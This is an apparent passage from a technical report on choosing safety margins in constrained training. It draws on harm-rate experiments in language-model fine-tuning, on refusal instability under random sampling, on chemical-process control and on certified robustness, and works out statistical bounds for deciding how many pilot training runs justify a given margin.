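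Entesari and Fazlyab suggest a buffer ρ to absorb this noise. Training would require the ramp average to be at most α − ρ instead of α, so ρ is the margin m and α is the deployment limit. The ramp average can't be negative, so with α at 5% the buffer can be at most 5 percentage points, which is half the error that a single unlucky example can cause.

The buffer itself remains untested. The paper gives no value for ρ and does not compare runs with and without it. There is an indirect test, though, because lowering α from 5% to 1% changes the constraint in exactly the same way as a buffer of 4 points. Entesari and Fazlyab did vary α, on the smaller Qwen model and the sentiment task:

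| α | Harm rate |
|---|---|
| 20% | 31.4% |
| 10% | 30.0% |
| 5% | 32.0% |
| 1% | 31.3% |

Making the limit twenty times as strict did not visibly change the harm rate. This may be because the limit applies to the probability of fixed safe answers, while the harm rate depends on what the model writes itself, so tightening the limit doesn't necessarily reduce harm.

### When a lower limit lowers the mean

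A tighter limit has a much more predictable effect on the quantity it limits. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* demonstrates this most clearly. Its method, LARA, doesn't train the model. It generates 20 answers to each prompt and picks the one with the highest reward minus λ times cost. The researchers chose λ using 2,000 prompts set aside for the purpose, and repeated this with a range of limits for Llama-3.2-3B.

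| Limit on mean cost | λ | Mean cost achieved |
|---|---|---|
| −2.00 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3.50 | 0.066 | −3.641 |
| −3.75 | 0.266 | −3.887 |
| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.131 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.376 |
| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.519 |
| −5.00 | – | Not achievable |

A developer who had to meet a limit of −2 but trained to −3 to leave a margin would get the same model as one who trained to −2. The most helpful answers already have a mean cost of −3.503, so neither limit binds and λ stays at 0.

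Once the limit binds, the mean cost follows it almost one for one. When the limit drops by 0.75, from −3.5 to −4.25, the mean cost falls by 0.735. However, the amount of reward the method will give up to avoid one unit of cost rises steeply, from 1.7 units at a limit of −4.25 to 17 at −4.5. A limit of −5 can't be met because the model doesn't produce enough safe answers to choose from. If the deployment limit were −4, the slack would be at least 0.52 but less than 1, and a margin of 1 would be impossible.

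In the middle of the range, the mean cost is about 0.13 better than the limit requires. This may be because the researchers chose a cautious value for λ, the weight on cost, instead of tightening the limit. They recalculated λ on 10,000 random resamples of the prompts and used the 97.5th percentile of the results.

LARA is close to a best case for this kind of control because it adjusts a single number without training the model, so there is no variation between training runs.

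### Runs of the same recipe differ

None of these experiments measured how many trained language models broke a stated safety limit. Entesari and Fazlyab come closest, because they repeated every setting with three seeds. The highest of any three numbers exceeds their mean by at least the standard deviation divided by √3, so their means and standard deviations give a lower bound on the worst run. For the smaller Qwen model on the sentiment task, the worst run was at 35.8% or higher, which is above the 35.0% measured before fine-tuning, even though the mean was 34.0%.

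The same arithmetic applies to the other settings. In six of the nine, mean harm was below its level before fine-tuning, but in four of those six at least one run must have been above that level. Some of these runs may have exceeded it only slightly, and the earlier harm rate is only a convenient point of comparison, since the algorithm enforces a limit on degradation. Still, the driving experiments showed the same pattern.

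Results from other recipes vary far more between runs. The paper also tests Antibody, a defence that changes both the original safety training and the later fine-tuning. With the larger Qwen model on maths, its harm rate over three runs was 49.2%, with a standard deviation of 12.7 points. The best and worst runs must therefore have been at least about 22 points apart.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, works out how many runs it takes to see through such variation. The book covers reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that a program can check, and it puts the standard deviation between seeds at about 0.05, or 5 percentage points of task score. To detect a true difference of Δ between two recipes, the number of runs needed for each is about

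n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · 2σ² / Δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. The constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With σ at 0.05, a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per recipe, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes about 99. A team that wanted to know whether a margin had reduced harm by 2 points would have to train nearly 200 models.

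Verma's figure is for task scores, and the chapter doesn't list the runs behind it, so it may not apply to harm rates. The harm rates from chance-constrained fine-tuning have standard deviations of 1.5 to 5.2 points, with a median of 2.6. If 2.6 is typical, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 27 runs per recipe, and three runs are enough to reliably detect only differences of 6 points or more. The method's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning is well above 6 points, but its lead over AsFT, a rival defence, on the smaller Qwen model's sentiment task is only 3 points.

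For this reason, Verma had to withdraw a claim that storing a model's weights as 4-bit numbers did not reduce its quality. The claim was based on an early result from a single seed, and a calculation showed that it needed more seeds.

### Ordinary tests may not reveal the difference

Training runs can look the same on a standard test but differ substantially on a measure that matters for safety or fairness. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) used 460 hours of recorded speech to adapt a speech-recognition system built on a language model. They repeated the training with six random seeds and measured the share of words each version got wrong.

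On speech like the training data, the six error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of one another. On Common Voice, a separate collection of recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points. The run that scored best on speech like the training data scored worst on Common Voice, so a team choosing a model by the usual validation score would have picked that run.

The differences also affected some groups of speakers more than others. The system made the most errors on Black and African American speakers, and its error rate for them varied by 4.68 points across the six seeds. The 95% interval calculated from one run was 1.76 points wide. That interval accounts for the choice of test recordings but not for differences between training runs.

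More testing does not remove this variation, because the runs themselves differ. When Ginjala and colleagues enlarged their test of accents from 2,333 recordings to 8,998, the interval for the ratio between the worst and best groups' error rates became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between seeds barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.22.

All six runs started from identical weights, so the seed mainly affected the order of the training examples and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Turning dropout off left 78% of the spread between runs on the main fairness measure, which suggests that the order of the data is the most likely cause. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech reduced the seed's effect on most measures, while training on the original 460 hours three times instead of once increased it.

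These are transcription errors, not harmful answers, and harm rates may vary by a different amount. But the experiment does show that a training recipe can determine ordinary performance very precisely while leaving other behaviour to chance. Safety could easily be left to chance too if the usual validation data contain few harmful prompts.

### One model can give different answers to the same prompt

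A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so the same finished model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. The random number that controls this choice is also called a seed, but changing this sampling seed only produces another answer from the same model.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much random sampling changes whether a model refuses harmful prompts. Four finished models each answered 876 harmful prompts 20 times, using five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures, which control how random the choice of words is. A judge model classified every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one kind of answer. The least stable prompts were mostly requests for copyrighted text such as song lyrics, while prompts with obviously dangerous words tended to get more consistent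 answers.

A single answer matched the most common decision for its prompt 92.4% of the time, so a test that asks each question once will misjudge some prompts. Such a test is also a poor measure of what a persistent user can get. If a model complies with a harmful request 5% of the time, someone who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

Sampling has much less effect on the harm rate over a large set of prompts, because the changes on individual prompts largely cancel. Even if each of the 700 prompts in the chance-constrained experiments had an independent 50% chance of a harmful answer, resampling would give the overall rate a standard deviation of only 1.9 points. Sampling could therefore explain some of the smaller spreads in those experiments, but it is unlikely to explain the 5.2 points on maths and cannot plausibly explain Antibody's 12.7.

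As in the driving experiments, more test samples per model would help separate this noise from real differences between runs. Larsen recommends at least three answers per prompt, which raised agreement with the most common decision to 95%.

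## How do chance-constrained and robust methods set a margin?

Chance-constrained and robust methods base the margin on how widely the cost varies. The more a policy's cost varies between episodes, the further below the threshold it has to train. Robust methods use a set of possible conditions instead of probabilities, and set a margin large enough for the worst of them. But nearly all of this work deals with random disturbances acting on one policy, so its margins don't cover differences between training runs unless a team changes what it samples.

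### From a probability to a stricter limit

Suppose that the cost C of a single episode may exceed a threshold d with probability at most ε:

P(C > d) ≤ ε

This requirement concerns the (1 − ε) quantile of cost, which is the level that a share 1 − ε of episodes stay at or below. If q is that quantile, the chance constraint holds exactly when q ≤ d. Subtracting q − μ from both sides, where μ is the mean cost, gives

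μ ≤ d − (q − μ)

This is an ordinary limit on the mean, with a margin m = q − μ, so any algorithm that can enforce an expected-cost constraint can enforce it.

If costs are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the 95% quantile lies 1.645σ above the mean. With d = 25, σ = 5 and ε = 5%, the margin is 8.2, so the mean cost must be at most 16.8.

Without knowing the shape of the distribution, a team can use Cantelli's inequality, which needs only the mean and the variance. For any λ above 0,

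P(C − μ ≥ λ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + λ²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to ε and solving for λ gives the Cantelli margin:

m = σ × √((1 − ε)/ε)

At ε = 5% this is 4.36σ. In the example, the margin grows to 21.8 and the limit on the mean falls to 3.2. The gap between the two margins widens quickly as the requirement gets stricter:

| Permitted violation probability ε | Quantile margin, bell curve | Cantelli margin |
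|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.645σ | 4.36σ |
| 2% | 2.05σ | 7.00σ |
| 1% | 2.33σ | 9.95σ |
| 0.1% | 3.09σ | 31.6σ |

The Cantelli margin is large because it allows for a very lopsided distribution. In the worst case at ε = 5%, 95% of episodes have costs slightly below the mean and the other 5% have costs 4.36σ above it. A lopsided distribution is plausible for safety costs. In Tetteh and Fleming's driving experiments, most episodes were within the limit and a few disasters dominated the mean. If a team used the bell-curve margin of 1.645σ on lopsided costs, up to 27% of episodes could exceed the threshold.

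Both margins depend on the policy, and training to a lower limit produces a different policy with a different spread. A team therefore has to search for a margin that works, or update the margin as training proceeds, rather than calculate it once.

### Searching for the smallest sufficient margin

Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020) search for the margin in *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*. They work on chemical processes, where engineers call the margin a backoff. They object to expected-cost constraints because, very loosely, a policy that meets one violates the limit about half the time.

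Their test case is a simulated bioreactor in which cyanobacteria make phycocyanin, a natural colorant. The policy controls the light and the inflow of nitrate, and tries to finish each batch with as much pigment as possible. Two constraints apply throughout the batch, one on the nitrate concentration and one on the ratio of pigment to biomass. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Train a policy with no backoff.
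2. Simulate 1,000 batches with it. For each constraint and time step, set the initial backoff to a high quantile of the constrained quantity minus its mean, as in the derivation above.
3. Multiply the backoffs for each constraint by a scaling factor, and train a new policy with a penalty for exceeding the tightened limits.
4. Simulate another 1,000 batches, count those that satisfy both constraints at every step, and calculate a lower bound on the true satisfaction rate.
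5. Choose new scaling factors and return to step 3, until the lower bound is as close as possible to the required rate.

The bound in step 4 is the Clopper-Pearson bound, the lowest true rate that is plausible given the count. Showing a satisfaction rate of 99% with 99% confidence requires that at most two of the 1,000 batches fail. Ten failures would match the required rate exactly, but a worse policy could easily have produced the same count.

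Step 5 uses Bayesian optimisation, a search method for problems where each trial takes a lot of computation. It fits a statistical model to the factors tried so far, predicts the results for untried factors with their uncertainty, and picks a promising one to try next. Each trial here means training a policy, but later trials take less computation because they start from the previous policy. The search never needed more than 13 iterations. It penalises a bound above the target as well as one below, because unnecessary safety reduces the yield.

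The researchers tested two versions of the reactor. In one they knew the equations but not the exact parameters, and in the other they had only a statistical model fitted to eight simulated batches.

| Version | Required satisfaction | Without backoffs | With backoffs | Pigment without backoffs | Pigment with backoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known equations | 99% | 51% | 100% | 0.167 | 0.163 |
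| Fitted model | 95% | 24% | 97% | 0.171 | 0.153 |

The backoffs worked in both versions, but they reduced pigment yield by about 2% in the first and 11% in the second. The policies without backoffs had produced part of that extra yield by breaking the constraints.

The 99% confidence applies to a single test of a single policy. A search that tests a dozen unsafe policies, each with a 1% chance of passing by luck, has up to an 11% chance of accepting one of them. Simulating more batches is easy, so the simple fix is to test the chosen policy once more on new ones.

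Other search methods can replace Bayesian optimisation. In *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020) solve an equation for the backoffs that make the satisfaction rate equal the required rate. They use Broyden's method, which estimates the effect of the next change in the backoffs from the effects of earlier changes. They also train a separate network for each constraint to predict the worst violation still to come in a batch, and apply the backoffs to those predictions.

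### Scaling down an over-cautious margin

In *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control*, Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2021) started from the Cantelli margin instead of simulated quantiles. They worked on a simulated process in which microalgae make the pigment lutein. They fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, and took σ directly from it.

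The requirement allowed at most 0.1% of batches to break any of three constraints. The probability that at least one constraint is broken is never more than the sum of the separate probabilities, so the researchers allowed each constraint a third of the total, or 0.033%. At that level, the Cantelli margin is about 55σ, compared with 3.4σ for a normal distribution.

A margin of 55σ would keep the process needlessly far from its limits. Mowbray and colleagues note that Cantelli margins are well known to be over-conservative, and they multiply each one by a factor between 0 and 1, tuned with Bayesian optimisation. When the factor is below 1, Cantelli's inequality no longer guarantees the required probability, so the only evidence for safety comes from testing the policy on simulated batches.

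The tuned policy satisfied all the constraints in 500 of 500 batches, both on the fitted model and on the full simulation that stood in for the real process. Its average score was 15.23. Control plans optimised without allowing for uncertainty scored 16.61 to 16.68 but met the constraints in only 5% to 7% of batches. The margin therefore lowered the score by about 8%, which seems well worth it here.

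However, 500 batches are too few to confirm such a strict requirement. With no failures in 500, the satisfaction rate is above 99.1% with 99% confidence. Showing a rate of 99.9% with the same confidence would take about 4,600 batches without a failure.

### Updating the margin during training

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, avoid the search by recalculating the margin at every update. Their algorithm, Canary, requires a mean cost of at most d and

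(1/ε − 1) × σ² ≤ (d − μ)²

which is the Cantelli margin rearranged. Canary estimates μ and σ from the latest batch of episodes, so the margin shrinks if the policy becomes more consistent. The rest of the algorithm follows CPO, which restricts how far each update can move the policy.

Limiting the share of episodes above the threshold is simpler, but when ε is small, violations are so rare that one batch gives a very noisy estimate of that share, as in chance-constrained fine-tuning. The Cantelli margin uses the cost of every episode, so its estimate stays fairly stable as ε falls. This advantage disappears if most episodes have no cost, because the mean and variance then also depend on a few episodes.

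Tangri and Calliess tested Canary with ε set to 2% and 30 seeds per method. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs on a limited battery. In PointGoal, a robot must reach a target without entering hazardous areas, and in IcyLake, an agent crosses a small grid while avoiding icy tiles. The version of CPO they compared with Canary limits the share of violating episodes directly, and CVaR-CPO limits the average cost of the worst 2% of episodes.

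| Task | Method | Mean violation probability | Seeds within 2% | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.2% | 30 of 30 | 81 |
| EcoAnt | CPO | 3.0% | 0 of 30 | 203 |
| EcoAnt | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0 of 30 | 123 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1% | 26 of 30 | 4.0 |
| PointGoal | CPO | 6.0% | 0 of 30 | 12.1 |
| PointGoal | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 26 of 30 | 6.4 |
| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6% | 26 of 30 | 0.67 |
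| IcyLake | CPO | 4.1% | 2 of 30 | 0.96 |
| IcyLake | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 16 of 30 | 0.93 |

Canary was the most reliable of the three methods overall, but it tied with CVaR-CPO on PointGoal and had the lowest reward on every task. Averaging also hides violations on IcyLake, where CVaR-CPO's mean was right at the 2% limit but 14 of its 30 runs exceeded it.

Canary's means are all within the limit, but 8 of its 90 runs broke it. On IcyLake, the reported standard error implies a standard deviation between seeds of nearly 4 percentage points, more than twice the mean of 1.6%. As in the lane-keeping and drone experiments, a few very bad runs probably account for this spread.

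### Separating drift from counting noise

These violation probabilities are averages over the second half of training, so they could hide a bad final checkpoint. Tangri and Calliess also measured how much each run's violation probability varied during that period. The raw figures overstate this variation, because even a frozen policy would have more violations in some batches than in others.

To correct for this, they divided the second half of each run into 12 equal blocks and calculated the share of violating episodes in each. They then subtracted the variance that chance alone would produce from the variance between the blocks:

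drift² = variance between blocks − average of p(1 − p)/n

Here p is the run's overall violation rate and n is the number of episodes in a block. If p is 2% and n is 1,000, chance alone gives a standard deviation of 0.44 percentage points. If the observed standard deviation is 0.80 points, the real drift is √(0.80² − 0.44²), or about 0.67 points.

On PointGoal, the drift was 0.61 points for Canary and 3.1 points for CPO. Canary's average violation probability was 0.9 points below the limit, only one and a half times its drift. A typical run could therefore comply on average and still end on a checkpoint that exceeds the limit.

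### How cautious was the margin in practice?

Canary's policies were safer on average than the 2% requirement, and most of the extra safety came from Cantelli's inequality. At ε = 2%, Canary's constraint requires the mean cost to be at least 7σ below the threshold. The median run ended 6.1σ below it on EcoAnt and 5.0σ below it on PointGoal. No run on either task satisfied the constraint, but 56 of the 60 met the 2% requirement because the real cost distributions were less extreme than the worst case the inequality allows. In a separate series of IcyLake experiments with 500 seeds, violation rates settled between a quarter and a half of whatever limit the researchers set.

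The bell curve was wrong in the opposite direction, and by much more. At 6.1σ it predicts a violation in roughly one episode in a billion, but the actual rate on EcoAnt was about two million times higher. On PointGoal the bell curve was off by a factor of about 30,000. A team that calculates a margin from a bell curve should therefore check the tail against real episodes before relying on that margin, especially when ε is small.

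### Setting the margin in the sampled risk

A margin can also apply to the permitted probability of violation instead of the cost. *Sample-average approximation* replaces the true violation probability with the share of violations in N sampled conditions. An optimiser tends to select policies that suit the sample, so the chosen policy will often do worse on new conditions. If the requirement is 5%, a policy that fails in 5% of the sample may therefore not meet it.

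Luedtke and Ahmed (2008), in *A Sample Approximation Approach for Optimization with Probabilistic Constraints*, analyse enforcing a risk level α on the sample that is lower than the true requirement ε. The margin is ε − α. The buffer ρ in chance-constrained fine-tuning is a margin of this kind.

The necessary sample size follows from Hoeffding's inequality. If a policy's true violation probability is above ε, the chance that it fails in a share α or less of the sample is at most exp(−2N(ε − α)²). With K candidate policies, the chance that any bad one gets through is at most K times as large. To keep that chance at or below β, it is enough to have

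N ≥ ln(K/β) / (2(ε − α)²)

For 1,000 candidates, ε = 5%, α = 2.5% and β = 1%, this gives 9,211 samples. A thousand times as many candidates would need only 60% more samples. If the policy must not fail in any sampled condition (α = 0), a more exact calculation gives 225 samples for the original 1,000 candidates, but fewer policies can pass without a single failure.

Calafiore and Campi (2006) also allow no failures in *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design*, but their result covers infinitely many candidates. It applies to convex problems, in which any blend of two acceptable solutions is also acceptable. For a solution with n adjustable numbers, a sufficient sample size is

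N ≥ (2/ε) ln(1/β) + 2n + (2n/ε) ln(2/ε)

With ten adjustable numbers, ε = 5% and β = 1%, this comes to 1,680 samples. With 99% confidence, the best-performing solution that satisfies all 1,680 conditions has a violation probability of at most 5%.

This result doesn't apply to neural networks because their training is not convex. Even if it were, a network with a million parameters would need about 150 million samples. The approach is more useful for adjusting a single number after training, such as a decision threshold. Suppose a team sets a cost threshold at the highest of N sampled costs. The chance that more than a share ε of future costs exceed it is at most (1 − ε)^N, so for ε = 5%, 90 samples are enough to keep that chance below β = 1%. Petsagkourakis and colleagues point to later scenario theory that covers nonconvex problems and could provide an additional check on a finished policy.

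### A margin against the worst case

Robust optimisation requires the limit to hold under every condition in a chosen set, without needing a probability for each, so the margin is the largest increase in cost that any of those conditions can cause. The Cantelli margin is also robust in this sense because, as Tangri and Calliess note, it is the margin needed to meet the chance constraint under every distribution with the given mean and variance.

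Protection against everything at once can be very expensive. Take a cost that is the sum of 100 independent terms, each of which can land up to 1 above or below its expected value. In the worst case all 100 go wrong together, which takes a margin of 100. Bertsimas and Sim (2004), in *The Price of Robustness*, proposed guarding against the worst values of only Γ terms at a time. If the n terms are independent and equally likely to deviate in either direction, the probability of breaking the limit is at most

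exp(−Γ²/(2n))

With 100 terms, a margin of 24.5 keeps this probability below 5%, and a margin of 30.3 keeps it below 1%. A team that accepts a 1% risk therefore needs less than a third of the full margin.

The smaller margin depends on the terms being independent, because independent errors largely cancel. If a single fault, such as a badly calibrated sensor, raises all 100 terms together, a margin of 30 could fail completely. A cost model that misjudges a whole category of harmful answers could cause the same problem.

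### Training at a larger radius than the test

Some researchers who train image classifiers to resist tampering use a margin against a set of conditions. The conditions are the changes an attacker may make to an image, which can alter the brightness of every pixel by up to a fixed amount, the *radius*. An image is certified if a verification program can prove that no change within the radius makes the classifier wrong. Training a classifier at a larger radius than the one in the test therefore trains it to a stricter limit.

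Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, found that models trained at larger radii generalised better. Their method calculates the range of values each layer could produce under attack, and trains on the worst case. On MNIST's handwritten digits, they trained at a radius of 0.2 (on a brightness scale from 0 to 1) for a test at 0.1. The proven upper limit on the error rate was 2.23%, compared with 3.67% for the best earlier result, though the training method also differed. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) also trains at 0.2 for tests at 0.1, and at 0.4 for tests at 0.3, with the stated aim of reducing overfitting.

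More recent practice is mixed. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, tuned eight training methods on the standard tests and published the settings that worked best:

| Image collection | Test radius | Training radius |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 for all eight methods |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.3 for all eight methods |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 3/255 for two methods, 2/255 for six |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 8/255 for all eight methods |
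| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 1/255 for all eight methods |

The table is weaker evidence about the best radius than it seems, because Mao and colleagues compared training radii only for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and fixed the radius in advance elsewhere. Even the two methods with the larger radius on CIFAR-10 are a doubtful example of a stricter limit, because they search for the most damaging image within 3/255 but then calculate the worst case only over a small box around it, a tenth as wide.

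At the MNIST radius of 0.3, the margin seems to have been unnecessary. Mao and colleagues trained at 0.3 with interval bounds and certified 93.80% of test images, compared with 93.10% in earlier work that trained at 0.4. Accuracy on untouched images also rose, from 97.67% to 98.54%. They improved other parts of the training too, so the gains may not come from the smaller radius, but the comparison gives no reason to train at 0.4.

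This margin mainly addresses the difference between training images and new ones. Results varied little between seeds in these experiments. Over three seeds, the certified share of MNIST images at radius 0.1 had a standard deviation of at most 0.10 percentage points for every certified training method.

### What would cover variation between training runs?

Most of the probabilities above describe disturbances acting on a single policy. In the bioreactor, the starting concentrations and reaction parameters vary while the policy stays fixed. Canary's σ measures the spread between episodes of the current policy. A team can estimate such a margin perfectly and still not know what safety level its next training run will reach.

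To cover that variation, the random quantity has to be the result of a whole run. Let J be the expected cost of a finished model. The requirement becomes

P(J > d) ≤ δ

where the probability is over training runs and δ is the share of runs that may fail. The quantile and Cantelli margins keep the same form, but σ is now the standard deviation between runs. If finished models have expected costs with a standard deviation of 3 and follow a bell curve, a margin of 4.9 keeps violations to 5% of runs, however much the episodes vary within each run.

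Pooling episodes from many training runs is not enough, because a pooled violation rate of 5% could come from one run in 20 that always fails. A requirement on individual episodes therefore needs two probabilities, δ and ε. At least a share 1 − δ of runs must produce a model that violates the threshold in at most a share ε of its episodes.

The sampling also has to change, and this takes more compute because each of the 90 samples in the one-number calculation becomes a complete training run. Petsagkourakis and colleagues trained one policy for each candidate backoff. Adapting their procedure would require training a group of policies for each candidate and bounding the share that comply. The runs should use the tightened limit, because the spread at the original limit may be different. Each model also needs enough test episodes to keep counting noise small. The remaining noise can be subtracted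 from the variance between runs, using the method Tangri and Calliess apply to drift.

Mowbray and colleagues recognised part of this gap and left uncertainty in the policy's own parameters to future work. Of the results here, Canary's 30 seeds per task come closest to a direct test. All 30 runs on EcoAnt complied, which gives 95% confidence that the compliance rate for future runs of the same recipe is at least 90%.

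## How large a margin can a few training runs justify?

The size of the margin that five training runs can justify depends heavily on what the team assumes and how strong a guarantee it wants. In the invented example below, the margin ranges from 4.8 to 12.3 for a deployment limit of 25. If the team assumes nothing about how costs are distributed, five runs can't support a 95% guarantee.

Suppose a team has a deployment limit of 25 and trains five pilot runs with the training limit also set to 25. It tests each finished model on so many episodes that measurement error is negligible. The final costs are 21, 24, 25, 26 and 29. Their mean is 25, so the recipe meets the limit on average, but two of the five runs violate it. The standard deviation is

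s = √((16 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 16)/4) = √8.5 = 2.92

We assume for now that final costs follow a bell curve and that lowering the training limit by m lowers every run's cost by m.

### Three margins from the same five runs

| Guarantee | Standard deviations | Margin | Training limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next run complies with 95% probability, if the spread is known | 1.645 | 4.8 | 20.2 |
| The next run complies with 95% probability, with the spread estimated from five runs | 2.335 | 6.8 | 18.2 |
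| With 95% confidence, at least 95% of future runs comply | 4.202 | 12.3 | 12.7 |

The margin of 4.8 is the bell-curve quantile margin applied to whole runs. It treats 25 and 2.92 as the recipe's true mean and standard deviation, which is very optimistic. With five runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is 1.7 to 8.4. If a team still sets its margin at 1.645 times its estimated standard deviation, the next run will break the limit about 10% of the time, twice as often as intended.

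A *prediction bound* corrects for this. For n pilot runs, the margin is

m = t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where t is the 95th percentile of Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For five runs t is 2.132. It replaces 1.645 because the estimated standard deviation may be too small. The square root is 1.095 and allows for error in the mean. Most of the extra margin therefore comes from uncertainty about the spread.

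The largest margin uses a *tolerance factor*, which statisticians have tabulated for normal distributions. *Reliability & Life Testing Handbook, Volume 1* gives a factor of 4.202 for covering 95% of the population with 95% confidence from five observations. The Cantelli margin that Tangri and Calliess use would be close to this largest margin, at 12.7, but it assumes the mean and spread are known.

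The pilots in this example average exactly 25, which simplifies the arithmetic. In general, the required reduction in the training limit is the pilot mean plus k × s, minus the deployment limit, where k is the chosen factor. If the pilots had averaged 23 with the same spread, each margin would be 2 smaller.

Drug manufacturers have a similar problem when they set quality limits from a few production batches. BioPharm International's *Specification Setting* reports that such limits are almost always too tight, so normal later batches fall outside them. It suggests widening a limit of 3 standard deviations to 3.5 or 3.8. It also quotes the statistician W. Edwards Deming as saying that Walter Shewhart showed samples of 4 to be useless for estimating a standard deviation and samples of 100 to be excellent. Few teams can train 100 pilot models, so most will have to estimate the standard deviation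 from a smaller sample.

### The next run or all future runs?

The prediction bound and the tolerance factor both have a 95% confidence level, but it means something different for each. If many teams each trained five pilots, used the prediction bound to set a margin and then trained one more model, that model would comply in 95% of the teams.

Some teams' pilot runs agree by accident, as happened with three seeds on two CRAX tasks, and these teams set margins that are too small. For about 28% of teams, more than 5% of later runs would violate the limit. Other teams set larger margins than they need, which offsets the small ones in the average. The tolerance factor reduces the share of teams with inadequate margins from 28% to 5%.

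The right choice depends on how often the company will reuse the margin. A company that will train one more model and release it needs only the prediction bound. The tolerance factor would be excessive, since it leaves the next run with less than a 1% chance of a violation. A company that retrains every month with the same margin has more reason to use the tolerance factor, because one unlucky set of pilot runs would affect every model it makes.

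Proschan, writing for the US National Bureau of Standards, made this distinction for intervals in general. One kind contains a given proportion of the population on average, and the other contains at least that proportion with a stated confidence.

*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) shows how much individual results can differ when a guarantee holds on average. Vovk built a spam filter with a target error rate of 5% and repeated the procedure with eight random seeds. The average error rate on test emails was 5.11%, but the individual rates ranged from 3.4% to 6.5%, and five of the eight were above 5%. Some of this variation is probably noise from the test set.

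More pilots reduce both margins, and the tolerance margin falls much faster. If the mean and standard deviation stayed the same, the margins would be:

| Pilot runs | Prediction factor | Prediction margin | Tolerance factor | Tolerance margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.335 | 6.8 | 4.202 | 12.3 |
| 6 | 2.177 | 6.3 | 3.707 | 10.8 |
| 8 | 2.010 | 5.9 | 3.188 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 1.923 | 5.6 | 2.911 | 8.5 |
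| Unlimited | 1.645 | 4.8 | 1.645 | 4.8 |

A sixth pilot run cuts the tolerance margin by 1.4. If a tight limit makes the model much less useful, doing a few more training runs may well be better than accepting the extra margin.

### Bounds that don't need a bell curve

A simpler method ranks the runs and needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It requires only that the runs be *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probabilities. Independent runs of the same recipe meet this condition.

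Suppose the team has n pilot runs and is about to start another run. Before anyone sees the results, each of the n + 1 runs is equally likely to have the highest cost. The probability that the next run's cost exceeds that of every pilot is therefore at most 1/(n + 1). To get this down to 5%, the team needs 19 pilots.

With five pilots, there is a 1 in 6 chance that the next run has a higher cost than any of them. The worst pilot in the example had a cost of 29, so a margin of 4 would bring it down to the limit of 25, but would guarantee only an 83% chance that the next run stays within the limit. The bell-curve calculation gets from 83% to 95% by extrapolating beyond the worst observed run, and the five costs can't confirm that extrapolation.

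The stronger guarantee needs many more runs. The earlier (1 − ε)^N rule, for a threshold set at the highest of N sampled costs, also applies when the samples are pilot runs. For ε = 5%, it gives 5.1% with 58 runs and 4.9% with 59, so a team needs 59 pilots to be 95% confident that at least 95% of future runs will have costs no higher than the worst pilot's. With five pilots, the team can be 95% confident only that at least 55% will.

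If the worst pilot run sets the margin, one disastrous run can make it very large. A team that trains more pilots can use the second-worst run instead. This takes 39 pilots for a 95% guarantee on the next run, or 93 for the guarantee on future runs in general.

Ranking methods of this kind originated in manufacturing. Shewhart wanted ways to make guarantees about mass-produced parts, and the statistician Samuel Wilks invented tolerance limits by analogy with the limits engineers set for such parts, according to the encyclopedia entry *Wilks, S. S*. The original paper on sample sizes was Wilks's *Determination of Sample Sizes for Setting Tolerance Limits* (1941).

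Machine-learning researchers now use the same reasoning under the name *conformal prediction*. They typically score a trained model's errors on examples it has not seen, then set a threshold at a high quantile of those scores. If the next example is exchangeable with the earlier ones, the probability that its score exceeds the threshold is at most the chosen rate. Vovk proves this guarantee and a version that holds with a stated confidence, and shows how to derive the second from the classical theory of tolerance limits. When the threshold is the worst of n scores, Vovk's formula reduces to the calculation that gives 59.

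A margin covers differences between runs only if each score is the final cost of a complete run. Holland (2020), in *Making learning more transparent using conformalized performance prediction*, distinguishes predicting how a finished model will do on a new example from predicting how an algorithm will do when trained on new data.

Holland's bound for the algorithm covers the loss on one new example after one new training run. Like a pooled violation rate, it mixes variation between models with variation between examples. Using one average loss per run avoids this problem if the team measures each average accurately.

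### Subtracting test noise

The pilot costs in the example are almost exact, but in practice some of the spread between runs is test noise, as in the racing experiments. If each model faces its own random set of N episodes,

variance of measured costs = variance between runs + v/N

where v is the variance of cost between episodes of one model. To estimate the real variation between runs, the team subtracts v/N from the observed variance.

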